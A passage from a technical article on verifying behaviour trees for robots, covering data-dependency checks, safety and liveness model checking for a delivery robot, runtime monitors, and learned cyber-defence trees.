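The planner's steps are the moves a tree can make. For example, a sequence can start its first child, move on when a child succeeds, fail when a child fails, or succeed after the last child. Other steps start a leaf, let it succeed or fail, and mark its data as available. If the planner reaches the goal, the plan lists, step by step, an execution that goes wrong. If no plan exists, the data dependency is safe.

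In the delivery tree, "dock" works only at the charger. An engineer can represent this condition as data that "dock" requires and "go to charger" produces when it succeeds. No plan exists in which "dock" starts without that data, because the memory sequence starts "dock" only after "go to charger" has succeeded.

"Go to B" requires a package, which "go to A" produces. This time the planner finds a plan:

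1. "Battery low?" fails, so its sequence fails.
2. "Not carrying a package?" fails, so its sequence fails.
3. "Go to B" runs, although "go to A" never has.

This is a false alarm if the predicate is correct, since "not carrying a package?" fails only when there is a package on board. The planner doesn't use this fact and treats both results of a condition as possible. The engineer can remove the alarm by declaring that a package is on board whenever the condition fails. The check then passes, but it assumes that the predicate is correct. Banerjee's simulated robot only pretended to load and unload, so his experiment never tested that predicate against a real package.

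The published steps for a sequence also cover only a single pass through the tree, in which a child runs to its end and nothing rechecks the earlier children. Suppose the battery reading briefly rises above 25% while the robot is docking, so the robot sets off with a delivery, and then the reading drops again. If the memory sequence keeps its stored position when halted, it resumes at "dock" even though the robot has already driven away. This does little harm here, because "dock" fails, the memory resets, and the robot heads for the charger one tick later. Finding such a case requires a model checker that follows the tree over many ticks.

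Köckemann and colleagues tried their method on trees from Magazino, a Munich company whose mobile robots pick goods in warehouses. In one fragment, if a node fails, the tree skips the next node, which produces a value, and later nodes then run without that value. This is harmless in the complete tree because the parent tree supplies the value. But the researchers say similar faults reach deployed robots and can go unnoticed for days or weeks, because they tend to be in branches for rare situations. When one occurs, the robot has to stop working.

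On the production trees, the planner found only minor cases of missing input. The researchers had expected this because several hundred robots were already running those trees every day, whereas a newly learned tree has no such history.

The speed test used three sets of 800 random trees, half of them faulty. Trees in the basic set had up to 3,463 nodes. The check took less than a second in almost every case. It is fast because each check concerns one piece of data, so any subtree that neither produces nor requires that data can be reduced to a single node that may succeed or fail. The slowest cases had three producers deep in separate branches.

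Each random tree had only one node that required data. A real tree with 100 such requirements would need at least 100 checks, which would still take only a minute or two. The researchers also used their own method to classify the random trees as faulty or correct, so the experiment measures the method's speed but doesn't test whether its results are right. About a third of the control nodes in a sample of Magazino's trees were types the paper doesn't model, though the researchers describe them as slight variations.

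A backward-chained tree already comes with most of the information needed for the check. Its table lists each skill's preconditions, which become requirements, and effects, which become data. A tree learned from recorded choices or rewards has no such table, so an engineer has to write one.

### Does the robot reach the charger in time?

The first safety property to check is that the battery never runs out. The battery counts as low at 25% and drains by 0.1% per tick, so the robot then has 250 ticks to reach the charger and dock. At ten ticks per second, the rate Ingrand used on his drone, this would be 25 seconds.

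The tree contains neither the drain rate nor any distances. The verdict therefore depends on the environment model:

| What the model assumes | Longest time from the first low reading to the end of docking | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any skill may keep running forever | Unlimited | Refuted |
| Driving takes up to 200 ticks and docking up to 40 | 240 ticks | Proved, with 1% of charge left |
| The same, but a person may block the way for up to 15 ticks | 255 ticks | Refuted |

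The engineer can repair the third case by raising the threshold to 26%, which gives the robot 260 ticks. The learning method could not have found this repair, because Banerjee fixed the threshold before learning started.

The structure of the tree also matters, because the robot has to detect a low battery reading at once. Here it does, because an ordinary selector checks the battery branch first on every tick. But the plain Fallback node in BehaviorTree.CPP resumes at the child that was running. If an engineer rebuilt the tree with that node, the robot would finish its current trip before checking the battery. A 200-tick trip that began just above 25% charge would leave it about 50 ticks to reach the charger.

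A model checker could handle this example easily. With the charge in steps of 0.1%, a 20 by 20 grid of positions, one variable for the package and one for the stored position, the model has about 1.6 million combinations of values, fewer than the 7 million reachable states of BehaVerify's version of Ingrand's drone tree. Reading a counterexample would be more tedious, because a run from a full battery to an empty one lasts 1,000 ticks and Serbinowska and colleagues' trace viewer draws one image per tick. Starting the model at 25% charge would shorten the run to 250 ticks.

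### Does the package ever arrive?

The liveness property is that the robot always eventually delivers a package. The robot turns back at 25% charge, so a full charge gives it 750 ticks of work. It keeps the package on board while it charges, so it can deliver only if the trip from the charger to B takes no more than 750 ticks.

If the robot drives at the same speed in both directions, it will be 750 ticks from the charger with enough charge for 250. The battery will run out on the way back, and the safety check would have failed before then.

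The robot can shuttle forever only if the way out is much slower than the way back. Suppose a door is 150 ticks from the charger, and B is another 10 ticks beyond it. The door opens after a delay that restarts on each visit, but it lets the robot back through immediately. If the delay is too long, the robot waits until its battery is down to 25%, reaches the charger with 10% left, recharges and sets off again. It repeats this cycle without ever running out of battery or delivering the package.

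| Delay at the door | Time from charger to B | Does every run deliver (AG AF)? | Does delivery always remain possible (AG EF)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 100 ticks | 260 ticks | Yes | Yes |
| Anything from 0 to 620 ticks, different on each visit | Up to 780 ticks | No | Yes |
| Always 620 ticks | 780 ticks | No | No |

In the second row, the checker refutes AG AF with a run in which the delay is too long on every visit. The engineer can exclude that run by assuming that, if the robot keeps coming back, the delay will eventually be shorter than 590 ticks. Analysing the tree cannot show whether this assumption is true, because it depends on the door.

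### What a proof about the tree leaves out

All of these checks assume that the predicates are correct. If the battery gauge reads three percentage points too high, the robot turns back when the charge is actually 22%, which is enough for 220 ticks. The trip back can take 240 ticks, so the robot can run out of power even though the checker proved the trip safe.

The checks also assume that each skill has its stated effect. In the simulator, docking always refills the battery, so checking a model built on that rule can't reveal that a broken charger would make the robot dock endlessly. If an engineer let the modelled charger fail, the check would produce this loop as a counterexample, but the engineer has to think of that possibility first.

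The same goes for properties that nobody wrote down. None of the tree's six predicates concerns people, so a robot that ran someone over could still satisfy both properties above. Rostamnia and colleagues sort the changes robots must cope with into six groups: knowledge, perception, actuation, system, mission and environment. An engineer could use these as a checklist. Under "mission", for example, they might ask what the robot does if B moves while it is on its way there.

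A retrained tree needs new proofs, just as a retrained network does. A property about the robot and its surroundings, such as "the battery never runs out", still makes sense after retraining, so a script can check it again each time. But a property that names a node may no longer make sense, because the new tree may not contain that node.

### Watching the robot while it runs

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a running robot and reports when the robot violates a stated property. It partly compensates for wrong assumptions in the model, because it checks what actually happens rather than what the model allows.

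*Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* describes how to generate a monitor from a temporal logic formula. The program LTL2BA converts the formula into an automaton, whose states represent what the formula still requires. The monitor keeps a list of the states that are consistent with the run so far. If the list becomes empty, the robot has violated the formula.

A monitor for the delivery robot could use the property that the battery is never low on the tick after "dock" succeeds. With a broken charger, it would work like this:

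| Tick | What happens | What the monitor requires at the next tick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Dock" is running | Nothing |
| 2 | "Dock" succeeds | A reading above 25% |
| 3 | The battery is still low | No state remains, so the monitor reports a violation |

The tree can use this report as a condition and run a branch that calls for help. A real charger takes time, so the property would need a longer deadline.

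The researchers had verified a drone controller on the assumption that the drone moves at most one square per tick. When they flew it faster, it violated both its safety and its liveness properties, so they added two monitors to a drone that normally moves two squares per tick. One reports a violation when the next move would end on an obstacle, and the other when the drone is about to reverse direction. In either case the drone moves only one square.

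The model checker proved that the tree with its monitors never hits an obstacle. Without the obstacle monitor, the checker found a run that ends in a crash. Proving that the drone reaches its goals took about 25 minutes on the easiest grid, which was 9 by 9, and the researchers did not complete that proof for any other grid.

The reversal monitor detects a warning sign, since reversing is how this drone gets into a loop. It can't detect a violation of the liveness property, because no finite record can show one. For the delivery robot, a similar sign would be two dockings in a row with the same package on board. A monitor for that would report the door problem when the robot returns to the charger for the second time.

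The researchers also generated monitors with Copilot, a NASA tool, and its reversal monitor reported one step late. By then the drone may have made the move that the report should have prevented.

Ingrand's robot runs the formal model itself, through a program called Hippo that calls the code for each skill. Anything the running version can do is also possible in the version that the checker explored, so the proved properties still hold at run time, provided that the skills' code behaves as the model assumes. The overhead on his drone was negligible.

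In this framework, a monitor is another process in the same model, and it can measure time. Ingrand's example watches a computer mouse and flags a triple click that takes less than 50 ms, which suggests a cheating device in a video game. A monitor for the delivery robot could flag "go to charger" once it has run for 200 ticks, while the robot still has enough charge to call for help. Monitors can also be used on trees with too many states to verify. Ingrand sees a limit with trees that change during operation, which would include a tree that keeps learning. His tool could translate the new version quickly enough to run it, but could not prove anything about it first.

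A monitor depends on its sensors, so one that reads the same faulty gauge as the tree will raise no alarm. A separate sensor for the charging current would let the monitor detect the broken charger even when the gauge is wrong.

### Has anyone verified a learned structure?

Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), working at Vanderbilt University, where BehaVerify was also developed, used genetic programming to learn the structure of a behaviour tree that defends a computer network. To reduce computation, *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* evolved the tree in an abstract game in which a firefighter with a limited view tries to contain a fire on a network of ten points. The best tree scored −19.45, the same as an expert-written tree.

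They then trained neural networks to make the decisions inside the tree and tested it in CybORG, a more detailed network simulator. Against an attacker that changes strategy partway through, the tree's average score was −19.56. The winning entry from a public competition, which identifies the attacker's strategy once at the start and does not reassess it, scored −32.03. Most of that gain probably comes from the tree's ability to change strategy, since it did slightly worse than the winning entry against attackers that never switched.

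Potteiger and colleagues tested the tree in simulation but did not run a verifier on it. The complete agent would be hard to verify because the simulator describes the computer network with 52 bits, so a table of a neural network's outputs would need up to 2⁵² rows, or about 4.5 quadrillion.

Checking the structure alone would be easier. The tree is a sequence that first tests whether it needs to select a new strategy, then chooses a type of action according to the strategy. A planner like the one Köckemann and colleagues used would report that the tree can choose an action before any strategy exists if the first test finds no need for a new one. The agent avoids this by scanning the network for three steps to identify the attacker's initial strategy, but the evolved structure doesn't show that the tree depends on this scan.

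In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) added a monitor to the tree instead of verifying it. They recorded 10,000 simulated attacks of 100 steps for each of two attackers, and the monitor uses these records to estimate how likely each change in the network is, given the previous state and the defender's action. If a change is too unlikely, the tree restores the affected computer to a safe state. The monitor requires no formula, so nobody has to predict what might go wrong.

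The researchers ran 1,000 new attacks by each attacker to see how often the monitor would raise an alarm in familiar conditions:

| When the monitor raises an alarm | Attacker that explores the network | Attacker that goes straight for the critical server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The change never occurred in training | 15 of 1,000 runs | 1 of 1,000 runs |
| Its probability is below 0.00001 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 782 of 1,000 |
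| Its probability is below 0.0001 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

Rare changes occur so often over 100 steps that only the strictest rule is usable, and the researchers adopted it. When the attacker switched to a strategy the agent knew, the monitor raised an alarm at the next step. The tree restored the affected computer and changed its own strategy, and there were then at most two unfamiliar changes per run. When the agent did not know the new strategy, there were many more unfamiliar changes because it had no policy for that strategy. The experiments show only that the method detects unfamiliar situations in a simulator, although Samaddar and colleagues conclude that it can assure safety. A later paper, *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026), describes the same kind of tree, including the monitor.

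For the delivery robot, a list of the ten predicate combinations seen during learning would do the same job, and would catch the broken charger even if nobody had thought of that fault.

A search limited to preprints found no study that ran a verifier on a behaviour tree whose structure had been learned from demonstrations, rewards or evolution. The closest cases involve language models. *Towards An LLM-Driven Unified Conversion Framework for BT and FSM* (2026) uses a language model to convert state machines into behaviour trees and back. The model checker NuSMV then compares the result with the original and returns any mismatch to the language model to try again. This can show that the tree behaves like its source, but it would not catch a fault in the source. *As You Wish* (2026) combines a language model with the model checker SPIN to plan missions for farm robots. A compiler then turns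 the mission plan into a behaviour tree, so a proof about the plan holds for the tree only if the compiler is correct.

Farooq and Iqbal verified decision trees distilled from the neural networks that controlled simulated drones. Since every decision tree has an equivalent behaviour tree, a similar check on a learned behaviour tree should need little new theory. It would still need a model of the environment, for which they used a grid with evenly spread starting positions.
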